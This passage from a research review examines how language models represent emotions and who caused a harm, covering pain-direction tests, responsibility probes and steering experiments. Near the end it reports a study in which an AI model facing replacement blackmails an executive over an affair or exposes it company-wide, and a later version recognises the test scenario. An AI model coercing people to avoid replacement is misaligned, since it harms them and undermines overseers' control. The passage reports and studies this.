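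Addressing the model as "you" is not enough to raise its score on the pain axis. The 60 kind messages address the model this way, as the hostile messages do, but offer praise, compassion or validation. They scored −0.03 on the axis, below the hostile messages in 24 of the 25 models.

The kind messages also serve as the pleasant control that a crossed design needs. On fear and negative emotion, they score close to ordinary chat, while the insults score close to the user's suffering, so these two axes clearly group the messages by pleasantness. On the pain axis, however, kindness is closer to hostility (0.46 away) than the user's suffering is (1.03 away). This axis may respond partly to any message that concerns the model, but the evidence is thin, because two kinds of ordinary chat, philosophical musings and creative requests, scored −0.04 and −0.08, about the same as kindness.

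#### Insults aimed at oneself

The most informative test keeps the user as the source and changes the target. The researchers rewrote 60 conversations containing insults, denials of personhood or rude criticism so that users said the same things about themselves. "You're an idiot", for example, became "I'm an idiot". Readings on the pain axis fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the category. The average across the three categories fell from 0.51 to 0.05, losing about half of its rise above ordinary chat. Fear lost about 20% of its rise and negative emotion about 9%.

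With the source and most of the wording held constant, the pain axis depends heavily on who is being attacked, while the other two directions depend on it only a little. The drop along the pain axis was also larger than the drop along any single random direction. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewriting changed slightly more than the target, but the other 41 pairs gave nearly the same drop (0.39, compared with 0.45 for all 60).

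A user who berates themselves may also seem to be suffering, and suffering users score low on the pain axis anyway. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the test rules out wording as the whole explanation, which seems right.

#### Vocabulary

Another test of wording replaced the language models with four sets of fixed word vectors. The researchers built a pain direction from each set in the same way, using the average of the word vectors in each sentence. These directions separated pain sentences from controls 84–88% of the time. But the gap between hostile and suffering conversations ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, compared with 1.03 in the language models.

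When S2's pain sentences changed from "I" to "he", "she" or "they", their average score in the language models fell from +0.84 to −0.07, and it fell in every model. With three of the four sets of word vectors, it rose or hardly changed. Language models evidently represent whose pain a sentence describes. Matching words also cannot explain the low scores of suffering users, because the pain direction comes from sentences in which "I" am hurt. Users who describe their own physical pain also write "I", but the word no longer refers to them when the model is about to reply, and they scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories.

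#### Whoever speaks next

Salvaggio (2026) bases a criticism on that last point in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, arguing that the direction may represent the first-person position of whoever is about to speak. An insult is aimed at the next speaker, whereas a broken arm has happened to the user, so the hostile conversations would score higher than those in which the user is suffering even if the model represented nothing about itself.

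Tagliabue and colleagues accept that reading activations just before the reply cannot separate the model's own pain from the next speaker's. To explore this, they swapped the roles in all 420 revised conversations, so that the assistant delivered the insults and described the suffering, and they read the activations where the *user* was about to answer. Hostile conversations still scored +0.46 and suffering ones −0.52. In the median model, the gap in raw scores was 0.77 times its size before the swap.

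This is the most informative of the added tests about source. The assistant now harms the user, rather than the reverse, but the pain axis behaves much as before, so it does not specifically track a hostile user. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where one set of emotion vectors represented the emotions of whichever party was speaking and another set represented those of the other party.

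The researchers also dropped the chat format and had the second speaker introduce itself as one of nine characters, including a nurse, a talking teapot and a masochist. Harm to that speaker scored between 0.57 and 0.60 under every identity, even the masochist. This suggests that the axis ignores the character's own attitude to being hurt, or that the models never took on the character. The replies don't show which explanation is right. Base models often got stuck repeating "I am Maria", and among the instruction-tuned models that showed any identity when replying as the masochist, only 57% of the replies stayed in character.

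Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as a shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the speaker was a human, an animal or an object. The drop appeared in 16 of the 25 models and did not appear when the speaker was one of the two AI characters. If the drop is real, the models are somewhat sensitive to whether the speaker could suffer the harm, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between hostile and suffering conversations.

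Finally, the researchers presented each scenario as a line between two characters in a book the user was writing, so that nobody was attacking the model or the next speaker. The raw gap fell to 0.22 of its original size. Part of this drop is unrelated to the target of the harm, because the fictional frame roughly halved the spread of scores along every direction, including random ones. The gap shrank more than the spread did, which fits Salvaggio's reading. But it shrank just as much along random directions (to 0.14), so the fiction test is weaker evidence than it first appears.

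Building the pain direction from first-person sentences may have made it speaker-centred. Jeong built emotion vectors from third-person descriptions because role-play and first-person writing had shifted the vectors in earlier work. A pain direction built from third-person sentences such as "she feels pain" might separate hostile users from suffering users less well, or not at all.

#### The tone of the reply

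The scores could also reflect what the model is about to write. In Claude, emotion scores just before a reply were far better at predicting the tone of the reply than at matching the user's message. Tagliabue and colleagues applied the pain direction, S2, to the models' output and found that it makes "hurt", "shame", "guilt" and "worthless" more likely and "calm", "relaxed", "fear" and "concern" less likely. A good answer to someone with a kidney stone is calm and concerned. The answers to hostile users tended to be different. In a separate experiment on the five highest-scoring categories, the models mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no human feelings.

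Replies in which a model agrees that it is incompetent fall near the opposite end of this axis from replies that soothe someone in pain, and that alone could produce much of the gap. Salvaggio gives a reason to expect such odd opposites, which is that the far end of a direction made by subtraction reflects whatever was subtracted. Here the researchers subtracted sentences about fear. Comparing the scores with the tone of each model's reply would test this explanation, as would reading the activations earlier, at the end of the user's message.

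#### The missing comparison

The harm tests fill only part of the table that the source-first claim requires. These are the pain-axis averages from the revised set, with the three rewritten categories in the top row:

| Who or what causes the harm | The next speaker is harmed | The other speaker is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The other speaker | +0.51 (insults, dismissals, criticism) | +0.05 (the same words aimed at oneself) |
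| A third party or circumstances | Not tested | −0.62 (grief, abuse, physical pain and so on) |

The top row holds the source constant and shows that the target matters. The right-hand column can't show whether the source matters, because a self-insult and a migraine have almost nothing in common except their target. The left-hand column could, but one of its cells is empty because no conversation in the study has, for example, a flood threatening the model's servers or a rival lab stealing its work.

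If such events scored as high as insults, the pain axis would represent harm to the next speaker, whoever caused it, whereas scores near zero would mean it represents hostility from the other party. Testing this would take little work, since Tagliabue and colleagues have published their code and conversations, and a few dozen new messages would be enough for a start. The test would be worth running on many models, because Keeman's results varied between them. When Keeman compared texts from two collections, similarity was 0.107 higher for texts that shared an emotion than for those that didn't in an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters, but only 0.011 higher in its base version and no higher in a Gemma model.

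The revised version no longer includes the earlier claim that steered models harm users to relieve their own pain, as Salvaggio notes. That claim came from separate steering experiments, so removing it does not affect the comparison of hostile and suffering users.

### What the overlap between anger and fear is worth

The similarities that Tagliabue and colleagues report show why a high cosine similarity between anger and fear would not establish that a model groups hostile events by their shared source.

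Averaged over the 25 models, the fear direction has a similarity of 0.68 with the negative-emotion direction, which consists mainly of anger and disgust. The directions come from single sentences about people, not from conversations with hostile users, and nobody matched the sources of the anger to the sources of the fear. A similarity of about 0.7 between anger and fear under hostile users would therefore not be unusual.

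The overlap is most likely due to unpleasantness. The direction for bad states of the world, which covers things like taxes and decay, has a similarity of 0.59 to fear and 0.73 to negative emotion. Nobody is to blame for decay, but it overlaps with anger and disgust slightly more than fear does. Sadness overlaps less, with similarities of 0.50 to negative emotion and 0.41 to bad states of the world, perhaps because it is calmer.

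The pain direction looks like an exception, with similarities of only 0.12 to fear and 0.21 to negative emotion for S2. The paper's abstract still describes it as nearly at right angles to both. But pain had a different baseline from the others, and the third version reports what happens when all the directions share one:

| What the researchers subtract | S2 pain and fear | S2 pain and negative emotion |
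|---|---|---|
| All controls for pain, neutral sentences for the rest | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last two rows come from 23 of the models, because the data for the two versions of Gemma 3 27B contained invalid values. Pain is closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66) when neutral sentences are the common baseline.

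A simple calculation shows how much of this the baseline can produce by itself. Take the neutral average as the origin. Suppose that pain, fear, negative emotion and bad states of the world each consist of the same unpleasant part *u*, with a squared length of 1.38, plus a part of their own with a squared length of 1. Bodily sensations have only a part of their own, and all the parts are at right angles. Against the neutral baseline, pain and fear share just *u*, so their similarity is

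1.38 ÷ (1.38 + 1) ≈ 0.58

which is the reported figure, because the length of *u* was chosen to match it. The average of all five controls contains ⅗ of *u*, since three of the five are unpleasant. Subtracting it leaves pain with only ⅖ of *u*, and also with −⅕ of fear's own part. The similarity to the fear direction then falls to 0.19 if fear keeps its neutral baseline, and to 0.16 if fear has the pooled controls subtracted too. The real figures are 0.12 and 0.08. Most of the fall from 0.58 thus follows from the subtraction, with no change in the model.

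Tagliabue and colleagues reasonably conclude from their table that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, as any unpleasant state would, and that something distinctive remains once that component is removed. The overlap of 0.58 measures everything that separates pain from a neutral text, while 0.08 measures what separates it from a mixture of controls that includes other unpleasant texts, so neither is the "true" overlap.

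The similarity figures also depend on how the vectors are built. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, the similarity between fear and rage was 0.90, and it rose when the researchers rebuilt the vectors from the features most distinctive of each emotion. Fear, rage, grief and awe then had similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 with one another, while love's average similarity to the rest was 0.74. Awe is neither hostile nor especially unpleasant, and the researchers attribute the closeness of fear and rage to arousal. If a study compares only three unpleasant emotions, their overlap may look like shared blame, when adding a fourth emotion could show that it reflects shared arousal.

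Overlap can still serve as evidence in the similarity test, because the test compares one overlap with another rather than with zero. The published pain data cover, at best, the half of that comparison that involves the user, and they include nothing about storms.

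## Probes for who is responsible

The pain study has no examples of harm from circumstances, such as storms, so it cannot compare them with harm from a user. Some other text datasets include both kinds of harm, with ratings of who was responsible for each event. Researchers can train a probe on those ratings to test the layer reading, which predicts that responsibility becomes readable at an earlier layer than emotion.

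### Responsibility and emotion in the same events

The most direct comparison comes from Tak and colleagues. They used crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short event descriptions that Enrica Troiano and colleagues crowdsourced. Each writer recalled an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, then rated it on 23 appraisals using a five-point scale, including how pleasant it was and how far the writer, another person or the situation was responsible. One description of fear, "A housemate came at me with a knife", has the lowest rating for pleasantness and the highest for other-agency, which means that someone else caused the event.

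The researchers ran the descriptions through ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. In each prompt, they gave two solved examples, described the event and asked for the emotion. At every layer, they used a linear classifier to predict the emotion from the activation at the last token, just before the model's answer. In all ten models, the classifier's accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, it levelled off at layer 10 of 16.

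The appraisal probes cover only Llama 3.2 1B. For each appraisal and layer, Tak and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the writer's rating, and measured how much of the variation in new ratings it explained. Predictions were poor in the early layers and much better in the middle layers, and no appraisal improved noticeably after layer 10. Responsibility and pleasantness therefore both became readable at about the same depth as the emotion, and neither had a visible lead.

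This counts against the layer reading of the claim, but only weakly, because the last token is a poor place to look for which grouping comes first. It has to collect information about the event from earlier tokens through attention. In Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 is the first at which the last token attends strongly to the emotional words in the description. When the researchers copied only the attention output from one event to another, the emotion transferred successfully only around layers 9 to 11. Layer 10 may therefore be where the information reaches the last token. The model could have represented the housemate as an attacker several layers earlier, at the word "knife", and a probe at the last token would have missed it.

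A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. A small neural network predicted the emotion from the early layers considerably better than the linear classifier did, although both were most accurate at around the same layer.

The responsibility probe may also be partly an emotion probe. Angry writers in this collection usually held someone else responsible, so a probe that recognised anger and predicted the average rating for angry events would do fairly well, even if the model represented nothing about responsibility. The selection of events makes this more likely. Tak and colleagues kept only the events for which the model's answer matched the writer's label, at least 2,700 per model. This is reasonable for studying how models name emotions, but it probably removed many unusual events, such as those in which someone was angry at the weather. Training and testing the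 probe within a single emotion would solve the problem. Fear would suit this well, since people can fear either an earthquake or a housemate with a knife.

#### The angle between anger and other-agency

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights form a vector. Tak and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each emotion's vector and the vectors for pleasantness and other-agency. The pattern fitted appraisal theory at every layer, but the similarities were strongest in the early layers, started to decline around layer 10, and were almost zero in the last layer. They conclude that appraisals form a foundation for the emotion representations and then separate from them.

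A less interesting explanation for the decline in similarity could be that the model distinguishes anger from other people's responsibility better in later layers. The early appraisal vectors come from probes that barely work, and two weak probes can point the same way because both rely on the same crude cue. Suppose the only useful number in an early layer records whether the text mentions another person. The anger probe and the other-agency probe would both use it, and their vectors would have a similarity of 1. If a later layer had one number for anger and another for other-agency, each probe would use its own, and the similarity would be 0. The similarity would fall even though the events are the same in both layers and anger goes together with other people's responsibility just as often.

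Tak and colleagues also changed appraisals inside the model, and its answers shifted, but they caution that appraisals may only accompany emotions or even follow from them.

### Probes for degrees of blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed responsibility in more detail but left out emotion. Their stories come from classic psychology experiments and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, not knowing that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and chooses that building anyway. The model has to judge how responsible or how blameworthy each person is.

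The probes predict five properties of the person in question: whether they acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The stories avoid two of the problems with crowd-enVENT. Every story ends badly, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting unpleasantness. People in the same story can also have different labels, as the general and the platoon leader do for foresight, so the story's words alone don't determine the label.

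In the three larger of the five models tested, probes for intention and duty approached 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes for foresight were less accurate, and accuracy for the other two properties varied between models. Accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers and then stayed high. For the psychology scenarios, the researchers always tested the probes on a type of scenario left out of training. At most layers of the larger models, the probes were also more accurate than a classifier based on word frequencies.

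The results are less informative about the order of processing. Yu and colleagues read the activations at the verdict, after the models had reasoned in writing. By then a model might already have written that the general knew nothing about the workers, and the word-frequency control covered only the original story, not this reasoning. The five properties also presuppose a human cause. They grade how culpable a person is, but the claim about sources depends first on whether a person or a storm did the damage. The study builds partly on the psychologist Kelly Shaver's theory of blame, in which people settle that question before they consider foresight or intention.

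### Emotional or not, before which emotion

Keeman proposes an order that does not mention the source at all. On this account a model first detects that a text is emotional and only later identifies the emotion. The evidence comes from the two collections described earlier, one with emotion words and one without. A typical text without them describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photo beside a small urn. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics, and trained one probe to separate emotional from neutral texts and another to tell eight emotions apart. On the texts without emotion words, the results were:

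| Model | Layer at which the emotional-or-neutral probe reached its ceiling | Best score of the eight-emotion probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 4 of 16 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 6 of 16 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 3 of 32 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4 of 32 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 4 of 42 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 5 of 42 | 0.989 |

The emotional-or-neutral probe scored 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. Removing emotion words therefore lowered the score for naming the emotion but not for detecting that there was one, and Keeman concludes that the two tasks rely on separate mechanisms. Another experiment is consistent with this. Disabling attention in the smaller tuned Llama, one layer at a time, cut the accuracy of naming the emotion by more than 20% at only one of the 16 layers when the texts contained emotion words, but at 12 when they didn't. Working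 out an emotion from a situation evidently depends on attention in more layers than recognising it from a word.

The difference in timing is harder to interpret. Telling emotional texts from neutral ones is an easier task, and a small loss would not show in a nearly perfect score. Emotional texts also tend to be more vivid, so Keeman wrote 24 vivid but unemotional passages, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, as a check. At layer 10 of the smaller tuned Llama, the probe gave these passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional texts. But their average was 0.32 before the first layer and about 0.17 at layer 7. The probe had reached its top score at layer 4, so some of its early success may have come from vividness or vocabulary. It clearly separates vivid texts from emotional ones only at about layer 10, which is where Tak and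 colleagues' emotion probe levelled off in the same model.

If Keeman's order is right, a model does not identify the source first, but it could identify it second. In the sequence that Ellsworth and Scherer describe, people sense that something matters before they consider what caused it. A model might likewise identify the source after detecting that a text is emotional but before classifying the emotion as anger. Keeman did not label the texts by source, so the study cannot show where this step belongs. Identifying the source could even be part of the first step. The vivid control passages contain no dealings between people, so the probe may partly detect one person affecting another. Neutral passages about such dealings, such as one neighbour lending another a ladder, would test this.

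#### Similarity within and across emotions

Keeman also tested whether texts from the two collections were more alike when they shared an emotion. The last column roughly corrects for crowding by treating 1 minus the similarity as a distance and giving the percentage by which sharing an emotion reduces that distance.

| Model | Same emotion | Different emotions | Gap | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
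| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.887 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.015 | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.011 | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.002 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.956 | 0.958 | −0.002 | −5% |

The tuned Llama 8B stands out in the raw figures, but the base Gemma is close to it after adjusting for crowding. Of Keeman's six models, only these two grouped texts more by emotion than by collection. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the grouping by emotion in Llama 8B and weakened it in Gemma, so it has no consistent effect here.

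The smaller gaps are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the gap is 0.001 for the base Llama 8B and 0.024 for the base Gemma. Keeman treats all of these comparisons as exploratory because the texts are so few. In them, emotion is a major organising factor in some models and negligible in others, at least when the alternative is the style of the text. It is unknown how emotion would compare with who caused the event.

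### Where other studies find emotion

Several other studies have examined which layers of a model represent emotion. Bollepally and colleagues found that their emotion probe for Llama 3.2 3B did about as well at layers 8 to 17 as at its best layer. Zhang and Zhong also found that emotional structure appears in early layers and peaks before the final one. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, report that models have a common representation of emotion in their later layers. Emotion directions taken from one dataset worked almost as well on another.

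In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) switched off individual sparse-autoencoder features in seven models to find which ones lowered the score of the correct emotion. These features first appeared in the middle to late layers and had more influence the later they appeared. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the earliest set changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while switching off a late set could change about 80%.

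| Property | Model | Where probes or features find it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral (Keeman) | Six models | Ceiling within the first 9–38% of the layers |
| Which emotion (Bollepally and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | Best at layers 8–17 of 28 |
| Which emotion (Tak and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | Levels off at layer 10 of 16 |
| Responsibility and other appraisals (Tak and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | Levels off at layer 10 of 16 |
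| Intention, duty and related properties (Yu and colleagues) | Five models | Rises until the middle layers, then stays high |
| Features that affect the emotion named (Shu and colleagues) | Seven models | Middle to late layers, with growing influence |

No result in the table has the source ahead of the emotion. The rows differ in texts, prompts and number of categories, so only the two from Tak and colleagues are directly comparable.

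Shu and colleagues selected their features by emotion label and did not isolate any for responsibility, but two of their findings are suggestive. Anger and disgust shared more features than any other pair of emotions, and Smith and Ellsworth's participants associated both with blaming someone else. Shu and colleagues point out that a writer who reports disgust may also have been angry, which would produce the same overlap. In some models, the disgust features also divided into those for physical contamination and those for people who violate social norms, which looks like a division by source within one emotion. The researchers searched for divisions only within emotions, so this doesn't show that the models group events by emotion first.

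### What models answer when asked about blame

Researchers can also ask a model directly who was responsible. In *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025) built CoRE, a benchmark that adapts Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study for language models. Its 308 everyday situations, such as discovering that a valued possession has been stolen, cover 15 emotions. They asked seven models to imagine being a person in each situation and rate it on 16 appraisals, including their own responsibility and that of others.

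The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the ratings and rotated the components to make them easier to interpret. The table shows what the first component mainly reflects, and the first component in which responsibility is one of the two strongest ratings:

| Who gave the ratings | First component | Responsibility first appears in |
|---|---|---|
| People (1985 study) | Pleasantness | Component 2 |
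| Llama 3 8B | Pleasantness | Component 2 |
| QwQ 32B | Pleasantness | Component 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Problems and effort | Component 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Effort | Component 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Pleasantness | Component 5 |
| Phi 4 14B | Pleasantness | Component 6 |
| GPT o4-mini | Effort and obstacles | Component 6 |

Responsibility is not the first component in any model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a broader notion of agency that includes how far oneself, others or circumstances controlled the event. Agency in this sense appears in the second or third component of every model. The rotation redistributes variance among the components, so their order is only a rough guide to importance. Including pleasant situations also makes pleasantness more likely to come first.

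Responsibility matters more for telling particular emotions apart. High ratings for one's own responsibility predicted guilt, and low ratings predicted contempt. Feeling cheated or unfairly treated was the best predictor of anger, ahead of unpleasantness. Fear was associated with effort instead, which fits Ellsworth and Smith's finding that fear depends little on who caused the event.

The distances between emotions, based on all 16 ratings, followed blame less closely. Anger was close to contempt, as expected, but guilt and shame were close to sadness despite the difference in blame. Guilt, shame and sadness also share a cluster in Claude. The choice of situations may partly explain this, since one of the sad ones is failing at something after working hard for it, and many people would blame themselves for that.

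These answers are weaker evidence than activations. Each prompt first asks which emotion the model would feel and then asks for the appraisal, and most of the appraisal questions refer back to that emotion. A model that has just answered "guilt" could rate its own responsibility highly because guilty people usually feel responsible, without considering the event again. The appraisal would then follow from the emotion, whereas appraisal theorists hold that the emotion follows from the appraisal. The questions also mention responsibility, so the answers cannot show whether a model would have represented it unprompted. Finally, the training data probably included appraisal theory, so the models could reproduce its textbook patterns.

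The ratings are not very stable either. Each model gave a number and explained it in words, and the two agreed only 52–69% of the time, depending on the model. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) reports a different result for responsibility when models rated someone else's situation. Llama 3's ratings of accountability did not differ significantly between six emotions, whether the question was about the person's own accountability or other people's. The ratings from o3, Gemma and Mistral did differ, but they did not reliably match particular emotions to particular culprits. All the models linked positive emotions to events that served the person's goals. In both studies, the answers separate good events from bad ones more dependably than they identify who was at fault.

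### Readable properties and organising ones

Even a perfectly accurate probe for responsibility would not show that a model groups events by who caused them. The probe can rely on a small but consistent difference in the activations, whereas the model groups events by responsibility only if responsibility accounts for much of the variation among those activations.

Suppose that one coordinate of an activation is +1 if a person caused the event and −1 if circumstances did, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another coordinate is +10 for pleasant events and −10 for unpleasant ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The source probe makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, while one standard deviation is enough to mislead the pleasantness probe. The total variance is 1 + 0.16 + 100 + 100 ≈ 201, of which the source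 contributes 1 and pleasantness 100:

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Pleasantness | 84% | 50% |

Ranking the two properties by accuracy would put the source first, although the activations are arranged almost entirely by pleasantness and noise.

In Keeman's smaller tuned Llama, texts from the two collections were barely closer together when they shared an emotion, yet an emotion probe trained on the texts without emotion words scored 0.924 on those with them. Similarly, we can't tell from the 90% accuracy that Yu and colleagues report for duty whether stories about neglected duties lie near one another.

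A probe's direction also may not be the only one that carries the information. Bollepally and colleagues trained a second emotion probe that had to rely on fewer of the activation's numbers, and it reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the full probe. They infer that the information is spread over many partly redundant dimensions. Removing one responsibility direction, or measuring its length, could therefore understate how much of the variation is due to responsibility.

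Researchers could use the crowd-enVENT collection for a first test of how models group events, because every event in it has both an emotion label and ratings of responsibility. They could apply the regression described earlier, with shared emotion, shared source and similar pleasantness as predictors. It would help to include the events that the model labels wrongly, since those are more likely to combine an emotion with an unusual source. The collection is not balanced, and angry events that nobody caused may be too rare to analyse. Fear is more promising, because the fear label can cover attacks, accidents and illnesses.

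## Steering: changing the source or the emotion inside the model

Suppose a model has read that lightning wiped an assistant's finished work. If the model derives the emotion from the source, changing the represented source from lightning to a saboteur should shift the represented emotion towards anger. But changing the represented emotion from sadness to anger should leave lightning as the source. The causal reading of the claim needs both results, because the first alone would also occur if anger and blame were a single pattern in the activations, so that adding one always added the other.

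### Changing who is responsible

Tak and colleagues came closest to testing the first half of this prediction. In Llama 3.2 1B, they took the other-agency vector from their appraisal probes and removed what it shared with the vectors for other appraisals. Otherwise the vector would also carry unpleasantness, since people rarely hold someone else responsible for good events. They then added the remaining vector to the model's activations at one layer, at increasing strengths, and recorded which of 13 emotions the model named for each event.

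At layer 9 of 16, raising other-agency made anger a much more common answer, and lowering it did the same for guilt. The researchers then changed pleasantness at the same time, and these emotions became more common:

| | Other-agency raised | Other-agency lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness raised | Joy | Pride |
| Pleasantness lowered | Anger | Guilt and fear |

Lowering other-agency, the model's representation of someone else having caused the event, made joy disappear from the pleasant answers and anger from the unpleasant ones. This is close to what appraisal theory predicts, because people feel pride and guilt about things they have done themselves.

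The paper's introduction gives a different example, in which raising *self*-agency turns sadness into guilt. That would be a cleaner test of the source, since both emotions are unpleasant and mainly the blame changes. But Tak and colleagues report results only for other-agency, pleasantness and predictability. Lowering other-agency is not the same as raising self-agency, because an event can be nobody's fault.

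They also give no success rate for individual events. Their charts show how often the model gave each answer at each dose, but they trace how individual answers changed only for pleasantness. So the additional "guilty" answers could have replaced anger, sadness or shame.

The intervention gave plausible results only in the middle layers, roughly 9 to 11. In early layers, strong interventions had odd effects. For example, increasing pleasantness made joy and pride rarer. Tak and colleagues think the middle layers overwrite early changes. The early appraisal probes were also poor, so the vectors may not have represented responsibility.

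The appraisal vectors had very little effect in late layers. Adding the emotions' own vectors, however, became much more effective after layer 9 and still worked in later layers if the dose was large enough. This difference is the best evidence so far for the causal reading, because we would expect it if the model used responsibility to determine the emotion in the middle layers and did not use it after that.

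The other-agency vector may instead have worked by adding anger directly, and stopped working once it contained none. The researchers removed the other appraisals from this vector, but not the emotions, and the probes showed that it overlapped with the anger vector in the middle layers but not in the last one. Repeating the test at layer 9 with the anger vector also removed would help tell the two explanations apart.

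Tak and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size. Since the model had to choose among 13 emotions, any disturbance could have changed its answers. But opposite changes led to different and sensible emotions, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce. The researchers did not measure side effects on other tasks, although they recommend doing so before anyone uses the method.

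They also did not run the reverse test. When they added emotion vectors, they checked only which emotion the model named. Applying their responsibility probes after adding anger, or asking the model who was at fault, would have tested the second half of the prediction.

### Does changing the emotion change the culprit?

Sofroniew and colleagues published some Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs that are relevant to the reverse test, although they produced them for other purposes. In one, David is afraid because Jack has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt, and a friend asks how she can help. Without steering, David replies that he is afraid Jack will kill him. When the researchers subtracted the fear vector, David sounded less afraid, saying he was glad she had asked and that he was "in a bit of a bind", but he still reported the debt and Jack's threat.

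The causal reading predicts this result, but it is only one example, and the model could copy Jack's threat from the prompt. In a similar example, David is furious about his wife's infidelity. Subtracting anger made him say that he was very happy and unsure what to do, with no mention of his wife. We can't tell from the reply whether the model had stopped representing her as the culprit or had no reason to mention her.

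The researchers also asked "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation while adding each of 12 emotion vectors. The model never invented an event or a culprit. It said it lacked context, sometimes in a tone that fitted the emotion. The vectors evidently don't make the model tell a particular story. But the question has an obvious correct answer, so a weak tendency to blame someone might not show.

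The "hostile" vector provides stronger evidence against a one-way relationship. The researchers asked the model to describe certain activities and added the vector at the words that named them. At 0.3 times the strength of a typical activation, the model still described explaining science simply, but with contempt. At 0.5 times, it stopped describing the activity and berated the user for trying to intimidate people. For another activity, it told the user that it would not stand there and be accused. Nobody had accused or threatened it, so changing the emotion seems to have made the model treat the user as the culprit.

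Tagliabue and colleagues saw something similar when they added their pain direction to 25 models. They used deliberately dull prompts, such as a sentence about putting receipts in a drawer, followed by "I feel:". Adding a small amount of the direction produced vague discomfort, and adding more produced statements of worthlessness and failure. The narrator found fault with itself, though it had done nothing wrong in the prompt. Some models, especially base models, also switched to calling "you" a liar.

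Neither result proves that emotion determines the source. In the algebra from the opening section, an anger vector built from unbalanced stories contained +0.5 *s*, where *s* marks the presence of a culprit. Adding twice that vector adds a full *s*. A reverse test would then seem to show that anger had changed the source, even in a model where emotion has no influence on the source. Nobody balanced the sources in the texts used to build the "hostile" vector or the pain direction, so both could have contained a source component that produced the blame.

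### Whether different emotions change behaviour differently

If emotion vectors mainly encoded the source, then emotions that people usually attribute to the same source should affect behaviour in similar ways. The preference experiment in Claude cannot test this, because its results mostly reflect pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues steered half of 64 activities and left the other half as controls. Steering with "hostile" lowered the steered activities by 303 points, so an activity previously level with another would win about 15% of comparisons between them. Steering with "blissful" raised them by 212 points, which would give the same activity about 77% of those comparisons.

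The researchers tested 35 vectors this way. Before steering, they had measured how well each vector's score on an activity predicted the model's preference for it (the correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile"). Across the 35 vectors, these correlations had a 0.85 correlation with the steering effects, so the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them the most. But how strongly an emotion was linked to preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (a correlation of 0.76). Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

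A test of blackmail is more useful for comparing unpleasant emotions. The assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The emails stay the same while the researchers add or subtract emotion vectors, so the source of the threat does not change. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The percentages below come from one version of the scenario, at a strength of 0.05:

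| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Angry" added | Most frequent at a strength of about 0.025, then declines |
| "Sad" added | Less frequent |
| "Happy" added | Less frequent |
| "Nervous" subtracted | More frequent |

Steering toward anger produced less blackmail at high strengths because the assistant stopped planning and exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Steering toward sadness or happiness also reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results.

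A source-based code could explain the contrast between anger and sadness. The two emotions usually have different sources, so a vector meaning only "somebody did this" could encourage retaliation, while one meaning "nobody did this" could encourage resignation. The contrast between desperation and sadness is harder to explain this way. Neither emotion needs a culprit and both are unpleasant, yet desperation raised the blackmail rate and sadness lowered it. Urgency seems a better explanation than blame, although nobody has labelled the sources in the stories these vectors came from.

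Anger and fear can also have similar effects. When users described implausible beliefs, such as being able to paint the future, steering Claude toward "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" made its replies harsher. This could be because these emotions share a source, but their agitation and unpleasantness would explain it just as well.

#### Pain, sadness and fear

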